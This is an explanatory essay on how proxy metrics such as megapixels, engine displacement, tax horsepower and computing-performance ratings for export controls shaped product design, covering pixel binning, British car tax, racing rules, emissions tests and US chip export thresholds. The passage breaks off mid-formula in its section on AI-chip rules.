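Halving a pixel's width quarters its area and the number of photons it collects, which halves its signal-to-noise ratio. For example, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, while one half as wide collects 2,500 and has a ratio of 50. Viewers see the noise as coloured speckles, mostly in pictures taken indoors or at night. In very dim light, the sensor's electronics add noise to the random variation in photons, so small pixels do even worse than this calculation implies.

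A higher megapixel count does not always mean proportionally smaller pixels, because the manufacturer can also enlarge the sensor. In 2012, Scientific American compared two HTC phones, one with 16 megapixels of 1.12 µm each and one with 8 megapixels of 1.4 µm each. These figures imply that the 16-megapixel sensor had about 28% more area. But most phone makers did not publish pixel or sensor sizes at the time, so shoppers could rarely tell whether extra megapixels came from a bigger sensor or smaller pixels.

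### Pixel binning and zoom

Phones with very high pixel counts seldom need to output all those pixels. In *pixel binning*, the sensor combines neighbouring pixels and treats them as one. In low light, the HP2 combines pixels in groups of four or 16, producing a picture of 50 or 12.5 megapixels.

Adding 16 pixels together makes the signal 16 times as large. The random variations partly cancel, so the noise grows only fourfold and the signal-to-noise ratio is four times that of one small pixel. A single 2.4 µm pixel would have the same advantage. In the table, photons and signal-to-noise are relative to one small pixel, and the last column shows how much contrast a perfect f/1.8 lens leaves in the finest pattern each setting can record.

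| Pixels combined | Picture | Effective pixel width | Photons | Signal-to-noise | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 megapixels | 0.6 µm | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 50 megapixels | 1.2 µm | 4 | 2 | 49% |
| 16 | 12.5 megapixels | 2.4 µm | 16 | 4 | 74% |

This arithmetic rebuts much of the complaint about small pixels. The total light a sensor collects depends on its area, not its number of pixels, so shrinking a noisy high-resolution picture in software makes it cleaner. diglloyd's *Are More Pixels Better at High ISO?* makes this argument about two Nikon cameras with sensors of the same size, the D3 and the D3x, which has 24 megapixels, twice as many as the D3. The shrunken D3x picture should have about as much noise as the D3 picture, and fewer of the errors that cameras make when they reconstruct colour. The cameras' sensors and electronics also differ in other ways, so comparing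 them cannot settle the general question.

Binned pixels can still be noisier than one large pixel, mainly in the dark. If the electronics add the same noise each time they read a pixel, reading 16 small pixels separately adds four times as much of this noise as reading one large pixel. Android Authority's *Samsung's latest 200MP sensor could be a fantastic upgrade for Galaxy S27* (2026) still describes the tiny pixels of such sensors as a drawback for image quality.

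In return, a high-resolution sensor allows zoom without a longer lens. The central quarter of a 200-megapixel sensor contains 50 million pixels, which can be combined in fours to give a 12.5-megapixel picture at 2x zoom. The central sixteenth gives 12.5 megapixels at 4x, but with no pixels left to combine, so noise and diffraction have their full effect. According to Mohammed's *Samsung Unveils 200 MP ISOCELL with Advanced Low-Light Performance*, the HP5, a later 200-megapixel sensor with 0.5 µm pixels, is advertised as offering 2x zoom, or 6x behind a 3x telephoto lens.

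Simons (2026), in *This Ultra phone could destroy Samsung and Google with long-overdue zoom camera*, writes that the vivo X100 Ultra, the first phone with a 200-megapixel telephoto camera, has great long-range zoom. Extra pixels also have other uses. The HP2 sensor uses all 200 million for focusing, and 8K video needs about 33 megapixels per frame, more than a 12.5-megapixel sensor can supply.

Phone sensors have also improved without a change in pixel count or pixel size. *Samsung 發表 2 億像素 ISOCELL HPC 首用 DeepPix 技術支援 16-bit RAW* (alex, 2026) reports that Samsung's newest model in August 2026, the ISOCELL HPC, has 200 million pixels of 0.6 µm on a 1/1.3-inch chip. The HP2 had the same figures three years earlier. But Notebookcheck reports that each pixel of the new sensor can hold 60% more charge than in the previous generation. That raises the highest signal-to-noise ratio a pixel can reach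 by about 26% (√1.6 ≈ 1.26) and helps the camera record bright and dark areas in one picture.

### What viewers notice

In a study presented in 2020, Triantaphillidou and colleagues tested how much pixel count matters by itself by simulating cameras that differed only in resolution. They reduced 100-megapixel photographs of 14 scenes in steps, down to a fraction of a megapixel, and showed every version at the same size on a good desktop monitor. Observers adjusted the sharpness of a reference picture until its quality matched that of the test picture. The researchers measured quality in just-noticeable differences, the smallest differences that viewers can reliably detect.

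Going from 100 to 6 megapixels lowered quality by less than two of these steps. When observers gave star ratings instead, one star corresponded to 4.5 to 5 steps, so the 94 extra megapixels added less than half a star. Quality dropped quickly only when the picture had fewer pixels than the 1.2 million in the area of screen it filled. A picture shown larger, or one that the viewer zooms into, would need more. The simulation favored high pixel counts because the researchers deliberately left out noise. On a real sensor of fixed size, the smaller pixels would have been noisier.

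Saad and colleagues, at Intel, a US government laboratory and Ghent University, photographed 18 scenes with 23 phones, tablets and cameras of 1 to 20 megapixels. They held the devices by hand and used automatic settings, as most owners do. Viewers at three laboratories then rated the pictures on a five-point scale. Among the cameras from 2011 to 2014, pixel count had a correlation of 0.67 with rated quality, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Sensor size had a correlation of 0.64, but correlated slightly more strongly than pixel count when the researchers compared rankings.

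For cameras from 2000 to 2006, the correlation between pixel count and picture quality was 0.99, but the researchers call this figure suspect. It comes from only six cameras, three of them poor 1-megapixel models, so it is weak evidence that pixel count was once an almost perfect proxy and later weakened.

In the same test, 18-megapixel cameras scored a full point higher than 5-megapixel ones, a much larger gap than expected from the simulation. Cameras with more pixels also tended to have larger sensors, and some had better lenses. Pixel count was therefore still a fair guide to picture quality, even though the extra pixels probably caused only part of the improvement. It was a poor guide among similar products, since three 5-megapixel phones in the test produced visibly different pictures of the same scene.

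David Pogue of the New York Times ran a less formal test with prints of the same photograph at several resolutions. According to his account, reproduced by ArtisanHD, about 95% of the volunteers gave up trying to tell them apart. He had made the lower-resolution versions in Photoshop, and after complaints he repeated the test in February 2007, using a camera's zoom lens to vary the resolution. *Breaking the Myth of Megapixels* (2007) objects that both tests used a single high-end camera, whereas shoppers choose between different cameras. That is a sound objection to using the result as shopping advice, but Pogue wanted to know what the pixels contribute, so it made sense to keep everything else the same.

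### The effect of a number on shoppers

According to Triantaphillidou and colleagues, an industry working group on phone-camera quality found that consumers most often judge a phone's camera by its megapixels. In *Specification Seeking*, Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009) tested how strongly such a number influences people who can see the results for themselves.

In the camera experiment, according to PCR's *Study*, the researchers edited one photograph to make a sharper version and a more vivid one, then showed both to students at a Chinese university as samples from two cameras. The students learned that model A took sharper photos and model B more vivid ones, and that they would never print a photo larger than the sample. Time's *Swaying Shoppers* reports that 26% of those given only this information chose model A, compared with 75% of those who also learned that A had 4 megapixels and B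 had 2.

Another version of the experiment gave the resolution as the number of dots along the diagonal, which was 2,900 for model A, and 51% of participants chose that model. On a 4:3 sensor, 2 megapixels is about 2,040 dots along the diagonal, so model A's advantage shrinks from 100% to about 42%, although the cameras are the same. Camera makers have a commercial reason to prefer the unit that makes the difference look bigger.

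The participants might reasonably have assumed that a camera with more pixels would probably be better in other ways, as was broadly true of the cameras that Saad and colleagues tested. But this cannot easily explain the gap between 75% and 51%, because megapixels and diagonal dots give the same information about the sensor. In a similar experiment with towels, the participants produced the numbers themselves. Among people who simply chose a towel, 57% took the softer one, compared with 83% of those who first drew circles to represent each towel's softness and estimated the circles' areas.

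In two of the five studies, specifications had less influence on how much participants liked a product than on which one they chose. According to *We've got your number* (2008), a University of Chicago press release, participants did not necessarily like a product more after choosing it for its specifications. A higher megapixel count can therefore help sell a camera without making its owner happier with it. A manufacturer that spends its budget on a better lens may lose that sale, even if buyers would have preferred its pictures.

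### The perceptual megapixel

In December 2012 the camera-testing website DxOMark introduced the *perceptual megapixel*, a replacement for the megapixel count that is still expressed in megapixels. It rates a lens and a camera together by the sharpness a viewer would perceive. The testers measure how much contrast the combination preserves in increasingly fine patterns, which gives a curve called the modulation transfer function. They then weight the curve by how sensitive human vision is to each level of detail. The corners of the picture count for less than the centre, and the score uses the sharpest aperture at each focal length.

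Neocamera's *DxOMark introduces the Perceptual Megapixel* (2013) reproduces DxOMark's announcement that lens defects eliminated about 45% of the nominal megapixels on average, across more than 2,700 combinations of camera and lens. By the square-root rule, this is a loss of about 26% in linear detail. The average depends on which lenses DxOMark had tested.

Canon's 21.1-megapixel EOS 5D Mark II scored 17.2 perceptual megapixels with a Sigma 35 mm lens and 15.2 with a Zeiss lens of the same focal length and maximum aperture. An owner could thus gain two perceptual megapixels by switching from the Zeiss to the Sigma, although linear detail would improve by only about 6%. DxOMark intended the measure to help people decide whether to spend money on a new camera or a new lens.

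The reviewer Michael the Maven complains that the formulas behind the score are still unknown, so outsiders can't calculate it. Anyone can check a nominal pixel count, even though it is a poor guide to sharpness. He also finds that buyers read the score as a measure of the lens alone. A lens can score higher just because testers used a camera with more pixels, so the scores of two lenses are comparable only if both were tested on the same camera.

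The site, now spelled DXOMARK, has since become more open about its separate score for phone cameras. DXOMARK's *Smartphone camera image quality test protocol* gives the full formula with its weights. DXOMARK explains that in version 6 the overall score is a weighted geometric average of five sub-scores: main-camera photos, main-camera video, zoom photos, zoom video and background blur. Publishing the weights makes the score easier to check, but it also lets manufacturers see which improvements will raise it most.

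## Engine displacement in tax law and racing rules

Engine size influenced buyers, as clock speed and megapixels did, but governments also taxed cars by it, and racing authorities used it to decide which cars could compete. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to redesign their engines around these rules.

The formula for displacement, the volume that the pistons sweep, is

V = (π/4) × D² × L × n

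Here D is the *bore* (the diameter of each cylinder), L is the *stroke* (the distance each piston travels), and n is the number of cylinders.

### Why displacement once tracked power

An engine needs air to burn its fuel, and without outside help the cylinders can draw in only as much air as they have room for. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams, which is enough to burn about 0.08 grams of petrol. If the engine turns 30% of that petrol's energy into work, it gets about 1.1 kilojoules per litre of displacement from each cycle. A cycle takes two turns of the crankshaft in an ordinary four-stroke engine, so at 3,000 revolutions per minute there are 25 cycles a second:

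1.1 kJ × 25 ≈ 27 kW, or about 36 horsepower per litre

An engine twice as large had about twice the power as long as engines ran at similar speeds, with similar efficiency and air at normal pressure. Engineers later changed all three conditions. An engine running at 6,000 revolutions per minute produces twice as much power per litre as it does at 3,000, provided the valves let the cylinders fill completely in half the time.

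Compressing the fuel-air mixture more before it burns extracts more work from the same fuel. The efficiency of an idealised engine is 1 − r^(−0.4), where r is the compression ratio. Raising r from 5 to 10 increases efficiency from about 47% to 60%, so the same fuel does about 27% more work. Real engines are less efficient at both ratios because they lose heat.

A turbocharger breaks the link between displacement and power more directly, by using exhaust pressure to force extra air into the cylinders. With intake air at twice atmospheric pressure, an engine can burn almost twice as much fuel per cycle with no change in displacement.

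The US Environmental Protection Agency has kept records of new American cars since 1975. Average displacement fell from nearly 300 cubic inches (just under five litres) that year to 159 (2.6 litres) in the 2024 model year, while horsepower generally rose (EPA, 2026). Power per cubic inch more than doubled, growing steadily by about 0.02 horsepower a year (roughly 1.2 horsepower per litre a year), and the agency sees no sign of a slowdown. More than 44% of the vehicles produced for 2024 had turbocharged petrol engines, most of them with four cylinders.

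The Department of Energy's *Average Horsepower Reaches All-Time High for Model Year 2021 Light-Duty Vehicles* (2022) reports that horsepower rose 84% and displacement fell 40% between 1975 and 2021. These figures imply that power per litre roughly tripled (1.84 / 0.60 ≈ 3.1), so a displacement limit written in 1975 would have allowed about three times as much power by 2021.

Displacement remained a much better guide to fuel use than to power. According to the EPA, non-hybrid petrol cars' average fuel consumption per unit of displacement fell by only about 7% in half a century, while their average fuel consumption per horsepower fell by more than 70%. A displacement tax meant to save fuel would therefore have kept serving its purpose far better than one meant to target powerful cars.

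### Britain's tax horsepower

Britain's Royal Automobile Club (RAC) devised a horsepower rating in 1910 at the government's invitation. From the early 1920s British owners paid £1 a year for each unit of it. With the bore in millimetres, the rating is

R = D² × n / 1613

The formula leaves out the stroke, which was reasonable for the engines of 1910. Power depends on the pressure on the piston and on the piston's area and speed. The rating assumed a pressure of 90 pounds per square inch and a piston speed of 1,000 feet per minute, both common at the time. If piston speed is fixed, an engine with a longer stroke turns more slowly and gains no power. With the bore in inches, those two values give about 0.54 × D² horsepower per cylinder. Taking off a quarter for friction leaves 0.4 × D², which is the RAC's formula in its original units.

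Engineers soon exceeded both values. The Austin Seven, a popular small car of the 1920s, had four cylinders with a bore of 56 mm:

56² × 4 / 1613 ≈ 7.8

By 1924 its engine produced 10.5 horsepower, about 35% more than the formula gives. The owner paid £8 because the tax rounded up to the next whole unit. Ford's Model T was rated at 22.5 because of its wide cylinders, although it produced only about 20 horsepower. Its owner paid nearly three times as much tax for about twice the power. By 1935 the Standard Flying Twelve, a typical medium-sized saloon, produced 44 horsepower, nearly four times its rating.

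A longer stroke did not raise the tax. If Austin had kept the 56 mm bore and lengthened the stroke from 76 to 100 mm, displacement would have grown by 31%, to about 985 cubic centimetres (cc), and the owner would still have paid £8.

British designers built engines with long, narrow cylinders. These pulled well at low speed, which suited British roads before the motorways. But long-stroke pistons travel farther in each turn of the crankshaft, so sustained high speeds put heavy loads on the bearings. Narrow cylinders also left little room for overhead valves, which generally gave better performance and economy, so British makers kept the older side-valve layout for longer. They also offered Sevens, Eights, Nines, Tens and so on to suit the tax classes, although fewer models would have been cheaper to make.

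The tax also hindered American competitors. *A Ford For Britain* (Mac's Motor City Garage) reports that the Model T was Britain's best-selling car from 1913 to 1923 but that its successor, the Model A, sold much less well, and it lists the tax as one obstacle. The Model A's bore of 3.875 inches gave it a rating of 24.

Time's 1947 report *Autos Shift into High* describes how protection became a handicap for British carmakers, whose small cars sold at home but not abroad. They had to develop separate, larger models for export at high cost. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the tax. The Volkswagen Beetle was also small, but it proved more reliable on American highways and outsold its British rivals there. This suggests that engines unsuited to long, fast drives hurt British exports at least as much as the size of the cars did. Slow British roads had influenced the design of those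 engines, as had the tax. Manufacturers lobbying for a tax cut also had good reason to blame the tax for their troubles.

The government first tried a better formula. *Motor Car Tax*, a 1945 newspaper report, describes a plan to charge £1 for every 100 cc of displacement, which would count stroke as well as bore. *British Car Taxes*, another report from that year, says that motor experts expected the change to lead to better engines running at lower speeds. Parliament enacted the change in the *Finance (No. 2) Act 1945*, and it applied to cars first registered from January 1947.

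In December 1946 a member of Parliament pointed out that important manufacturers who had asked for the new tax now hoped to see it scrapped. Hansard (1946), the record of parliamentary debates, records the reply of the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, that he could not "keep pace with the changing views of the motor manufacturers". But he gave way the following July and proposed a flat tax of £10 a year on new cars "to divorce design from taxation", a phrase Hansard (1947) credits to one of his colleagues.

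The flat rate began in January 1948. According to the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015), the owner of a Rolls-Royce Silver Wraith registered that June paid the same £10 as the owner of a 918 cc Morris Minor. Time reported that the Nuffield group, which made Morris cars, planned to cut its range from 24 models to 12. A tax on capacity would have corrected the bias towards long strokes but still favoured small engines. The flat rate removed both incentives, but owners no longer paid more tax for a more powerful car.

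Older cars stayed on the horsepower scale until 1953, when a flat rate for all cars replaced it. Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* found that some small cars registered before 1947 were still taxed according to their RAC ratings after that change.

### Turbochargers under a displacement limit

Japan created its *kei* class of very small cars in 1949 and gives their owners lower taxes and cheaper insurance. Since 1998, kei cars have been limited to 3.4 metres in length, 1.48 metres in width and 660 cc in engine displacement. Makers use almost all of the displacement allowance. The Suzuki Cappuccino, a turbocharged kei sports car of the 1990s, had a 657 cc engine, and the Subaru R1 had a 658 cc engine.

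Subaru sold the R1 with 34, 40 or 47 kilowatts, all from the same displacement. The strongest version had a supercharger, a compressor driven by the engine, and 38% more power than the weakest. An informal agreement among the makers of kei cars capped their power at 47 kilowatts (64 metric horsepower), which the displacement limit could no longer do. The limits on length and width also matter, because they keep a kei car small however powerful its engine is.

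Italy had a single threshold, with a much larger tax increase above it. In the 1980s buyers paid 38% value-added tax on cars above two litres, about twice the rate on smaller ones. Ferrari sold Italians a two-litre V8 model called the 208, which had only 155 metric horsepower. In 1982 the company added a turbocharger that raised this to 220, slightly more than the 214 of its three-litre 308 GTBi, so buyers could get the larger engine's power at the lower tax rate.

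Racing authorities saw that engines with forced air would need a separate size limit. From 1966 Formula One allowed either three litres without a compressor or 1.5 litres with one, on the assumption that forced air would about double the power of each litre. Renault was the first to take the second option, in 1977. In the early 1980s an ordinary three-litre engine gave about 500 horsepower. BMW's 1.5-litre turbocharged engine, based on a road-car design from 1961, powered the 1983 champion, and estimates of its highest output reach 1,400 metric horsepower. Teams could use that much power only for short periods in qualifying, but even in races the two-to-one ratio was far too generous to turbocharged engines.

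In 1984 the governing body began limiting the fuel each car could use in a race. In 1987 it also capped the air pressure in turbocharged engines at 4 bar, about four times atmospheric pressure, and raised the size limit for unboosted engines to 3.5 litres. It lowered the pressure cap to 2.5 bar for 1988 and banned turbochargers from 1989.

The air an engine takes in per cycle is roughly proportional to displacement times pressure. At 4 bar, a 1.5-litre engine takes in about as much air as an unboosted six-litre engine (1.5 × 4 = 6). At 2.5 bar the equivalent is 3.75 litres, close to the 3.5 litres its rivals had. Compression heats the air and makes it less dense, so the true equivalents are lower. Ferrari's engine went from 880–950 horsepower in 1987 to 650–720 in 1988, and the one in the Arrows car went from 850 to 640 in race trim. Both lost about a quarter of their power when the pressure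 cap fell by 37.5%, from 4 bar to 2.5.

Turbocharged cars nevertheless won all 16 races in 1988. McLaren, with Honda engines, won 15 of them, but Arrows ran under the same limit and won none, so the results also reflect McLaren's car and its drivers, Ayrton Senna and Alain Prost. Measuring pressure was a sound fix because it added the factor that displacement had left out. Officials could enforce the limit by fitting a relief valve to each car in the race, which would be impractical for a tax office to do with every car on the road.

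International rallying multiplied the displacement of turbocharged engines by 1.4 when assigning cars to classes. Peugeot's 205 Turbo 16 had a 1,775 cc engine, which counted as 2,485 cc, just under the class limit of 2,500 cc. The authorities later raised the multiplier to 1.7.

### How much firms redesign to meet a line

A few engines just below a limit are weak evidence that manufacturers designed around it, since some would end up there by chance. Economists look for *bunching*, a cluster of products just inside a limit that forms when manufacturers design to stay within it. They call the limit a *notch* if the tax or duty changes abruptly when a product barely crosses it.

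Notches also affect prices. In 1947 Britain charged a higher rate of purchase tax on cars costing more than £1,000. Dalton confirmed to Parliament that some cars were now on sale at £999 before tax, and he did not object (Hansard).

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied two American rules on fuel economy. The Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps, so a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon incurs no tax, while one rated at 22.4 costs its maker $1,000. On fuel-economy labels, the government rounds the rating to a whole number, so 29.5 appears as 30. If makers ignored the rounding, ratings ending in .5 should be about as common as those ending in .4. The researchers found that automakers adjusted their cars' ratings to just qualify for the better treatment under both rules. No tax depends on the label, so makers adjusted those ratings just to show buyers a better number.

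Japan sets a fuel-economy target for each weight class of car, and heavier cars have easier targets. Under the standard in force until 2010, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just below 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kilograms. Each firm had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so adding a few kilograms to one model could help the whole company comply.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used government data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They counted the models in each 10-kilogram weight band and fitted a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bands at the thresholds. The curve estimates how many models would have been at each weight without the steps. Because the extra models at a threshold must have come from lower weights, they raised the curve below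 each threshold until its total matched the actual number of models.

At 1,520 kilograms they found 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kilograms 8.5 times as many. Kei cars bunched as well. Overall, manufacturers had responded to the fuel-saving rule by adding an average of 110 kilograms to about 10% of models, even though heavier cars burn more fuel.

When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new thresholds. A preference for certain weights might explain some clusters, but not this move. If anything, the 110-kilogram figure is probably too low, because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one weight class.

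The estimated cost is less certain. Heavier cars are more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee estimate the resulting loss at about $1 billion for each year's new cars. They applied the 10% share to all five million cars sold annually, but each model appears only once in their data, regardless of how many were sold.

They also found an argument for the weight classes, since a single target for all cars would be cheap for makers of small cars to meet and very expensive for makers of large ones. In their simulations, a weight-based standard achieved its aim more efficiently than a flat one if firms could not trade credits, but a flat standard with trading did better than either. Chip makers later faced similar thresholds in export controls, with much more money at stake.

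### Carbon dioxide per kilometre

Many European governments moved from engine size to emissions. France had used a tax horsepower of its own since 1913 and revised the formula several times, at one point taking gear ratios into account. From 1998 to 2020 the formula was

C/45 + (P/40)^1.6

where C is carbon dioxide in grams per kilometre and P is maximum power in kilowatts. A car that emits 120 grams and has 80 kilowatts scores 2.7 + 3.0 = 5.7, which rounds to 6. Displacement no longer appears at all, so a small turbocharged engine gains nothing from being small unless it also emits less. Britain began to base its annual car tax on carbon dioxide in 2001.

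Carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre are much closer than displacement to the harm that governments want to reduce. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide in any engine, so emissions per kilometre follow directly from fuel use. But emissions depend on how someone drives the car, while displacement is fixed, so regulators needed a standard test, and manufacturers could design for it.

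Europe's old laboratory test used gentle acceleration and low speeds. It also let carmakers start with a fully charged battery, raise the tyre pressure and test a light version of the model. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. It estimated that new cars' emissions on the road exceeded their test results by about 9% in 2001 and about 42% in 2015.

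The widening gap cancelled most of the apparent progress. The official average for new cars in the European Union fell from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre over those years, a drop of 29%. With the gap included, the figures are

170 × 1.09 ≈ 185 in 2001 and 120 × 1.42 ≈ 170 in 2015

which is a drop of only 8%. Much of the gap came from legal use of the test's loopholes. Volkswagen went further with a different pollutant, and admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised an emissions test and cut nitrogen oxides only while the test was running.

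The European Union began to replace the test with a more demanding one in 2017 and later required new cars to record their own fuel use. These records make it possible to check the test without relying on volunteers. For cars first registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol cars emitted about 24% more than their official figures and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on battery power or petrol, emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, because the test was based on owners charging them far more often than they did. The Commission has since lowered the share of electric driving used in the calculation.

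## Export limits on computers and AI chips

American export limits can close a whole country to a computer or AI chip, so manufacturers have more at stake than the carmakers who redesigned engines to save their customers tax. Since the early 1990s the United States has required licences to send powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, whose armed forces might use them to design weapons or break codes. The government has rewritten its definition of "powerful" many times.

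### Millions of theoretical operations per second

From 1991 to 2006 the US government rated computers for export control by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from a computer's design without running any program. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explains why in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). A rating for export control has to be a single number that is easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. Benchmark scores such as SPEC's are not independent of software because they also depend on the compiler.

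For each processor, the exporter multiplied the peak rate of operations by an adjustment for the length of the numbers:

TP = R × (1/3 + W/96)

Here TP is the processor's theoretical performance, R is its peak rate in millions of operations per second, and W is the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. In a computer with several processors, each one after the first counted for less. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists manufacturers' estimates of chip performance. A 550 MHz Pentium III Xeon was rated at 1,283 MTOPS by itself and 8,983 in a group of eight, so each extra processor added an average of 1,100, or 86% of the first one's rating.

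The metric had the same weakness as clock speed. In GAO's list, every Pentium III is rated at about 2.33 MTOPS per megahertz, every AMD Athlon at 3.04 and every PowerPC G4 at 6.17. Within a family, the rating was the clock speed multiplied by a constant. The first Pentium 4, listed under its code name, is rated at 2.67 per megahertz, 14% more than the Pentium III, although the Pentium 4 usually did less work per cycle.

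GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that government and industry experts agreed MTOPS was outdated. The measure left out the time a processor spends waiting for memory and the speed of the connections inside the computer. Specialists who met in December 1997 had already found that real performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

### Limits that followed the market

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limits back to 195 MTOPS in 1992. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The table combines the report's figures with GAO's. From 1996, it shows the licensing limits for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

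| Announced or in force | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military (from early 2000), 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials usually set it just above the rating of machines that were about to become common. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. The 2002 limit matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors.

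The president's 1999 report to Congress concluded that no level of performance was too low for significant military uses, so officials could not use military needs to choose a better threshold. GAO counted 172 military applications that ran on computers of 28,000 MTOPS or less, and McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an account that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS machine. Officials instead asked which computers they could still keep from foreign buyers. GAO objected that they had never defined "widely available" or assessed how the newly released computers would affect national security.

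In 1999 ordinary desktop computers exceeded the 2,000 threshold. A 400 MHz PowerPC G4 was rated at 2,469 and a 700 MHz Athlon at 2,130, while Intel's 733 MHz Pentium III remained below the threshold at 1,710. Apple advertised its G4 computer as the first personal computer that the American government had classified as a weapon, and called Pentium PCs harmless (Pessimists Archive, *This week the Macintosh turned 40*). Apple exaggerated the restriction, since civilian customers in tier 3 could still buy the computer if the exporter gave notice and no government agency objected within ten days.

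Much of the G4's high rating also came from a unit that performs one operation on several short numbers at once. The unit helps with images and sound, but much less with scientific simulations that need 64-bit numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimated that counting such operations could double a cheap processor's apparent scientific capability.

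The government had anticipated the problem, and in July 1999 the president announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS. But Congress had written the 2,000 figure into a defence act that required a six-month wait for changes. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. Officials had trouble keeping even their own regulations current. The bureau admits that one provision kept a figure of 500 MTOPS for years because officials repeatedly overlooked it.

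Most of the computers above the threshold raised little concern. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 of them to tier 3 countries, and only 141 (3.4%) needed a licence. For the rest, exporters had to give notice and wait up to ten days, so the burden was fairly light even though the measure was crude.

### Clusters and Adjusted Peak Performance

The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could link many unrestricted computers through an ordinary network and divide a problem among them. GAO reported that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. It cites an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which found that linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. However, clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines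 and needed more staff to run. They were also unsuitable for problems that can't be divided or that need an answer faster than a cluster can provide it.

GAO reviewed the proposed replacements for MTOPS. Regulators could count processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could use the Linpack benchmark, but its results depend on the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers could get around any benchmark. They could also restrict the world's 500 fastest computers, so that the limit would rise automatically. None of the three would have stopped a buyer from building a cluster, and many countries made the network equipment needed for one.

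The United States and Japan proposed a new metric, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, adopted it in December 2005, and the United States applied it from April 2006. The formula is

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, and W is a weight for its type. The weight is 0.9 for *vector processors*, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers. It is 0.3 for all other processors, because they usually achieved a smaller share of their peak speed. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

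The Bureau of Industry and Security works through two systems that use AMD's 2.6 GHz Opteron, which performs two such operations per cycle:

0.3 × 2 × 2.6 × 10⁹ = 1.56 × 10⁹, or 0.00156 weighted teraflops per processor

A Cray XT3 supercomputer connects its Opteron processors through Cray's own network, so the exporter counts all of them. An XT3 with 1,024 processors has a rating of 1.6, more than twice the limit. In a cluster of four-processor servers connected by ordinary Ethernet, the exporter counts only one server, which has a rating of 0.00624. A thousand of these servers would have almost the same peak arithmetic speed as an XT3 with 4,096 processors, but the cluster's rating would still be 0.00624, less than 1% of the limit.

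APP was easier to calculate than CTP and no longer gave credit for operations on short numbers, but it excluded clusters. Chinese clusters built from common parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and the bureau wanted to concentrate on specialised machines it could still control. This was a sensible way to enforce the limits, but the rating was now a poor measure of how much computing power a foreign laboratory could assemble.

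The new limits also relied on forecasts. The Wassenaar members set the limit for related software and technology at 0.04 weighted teraflops, based on chips that manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007, such as a 4 GHz dual-core Itanium. The fastest Itanium that year ran at about 1.66 GHz.

### Processing speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth

APP was badly suited to AI chips. It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so a chip that cannot perform them has an APP of zero. AI developers mostly train and run models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The bureau had good reason to ignore arithmetic on shorter numbers in 2006, but by 2022 that arithmetic mattered most for AI.

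In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips for China that met two conditions at once:

speed × bits per operation ≥ 4,800, and chip-to-chip bandwidth ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The rule measured speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplied it by the length in bits of the numbers being processed, so a chip got similar credit for performing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. It included bandwidth because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and has exactly 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Both figures were just inside the restricted range.

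The export limits applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. About a month later it offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance as the A100 but a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it cut the bandwidth of its next chip, the H100, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the H800.

A second rule followed in October 2023. It kept the strict licensing requirements for China but changed the measurements that decide whether a chip is restricted, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a trade law firm's summary. Chip-to-chip bandwidth disappeared from the test. The main metric became *total processing performance* (TPP):

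TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps in trillions per second, and b is the number of bits. The 2 is there because data sheets count each such step as two operations. The A100 performs 156 trillion steps per second with 16-bit numbers:

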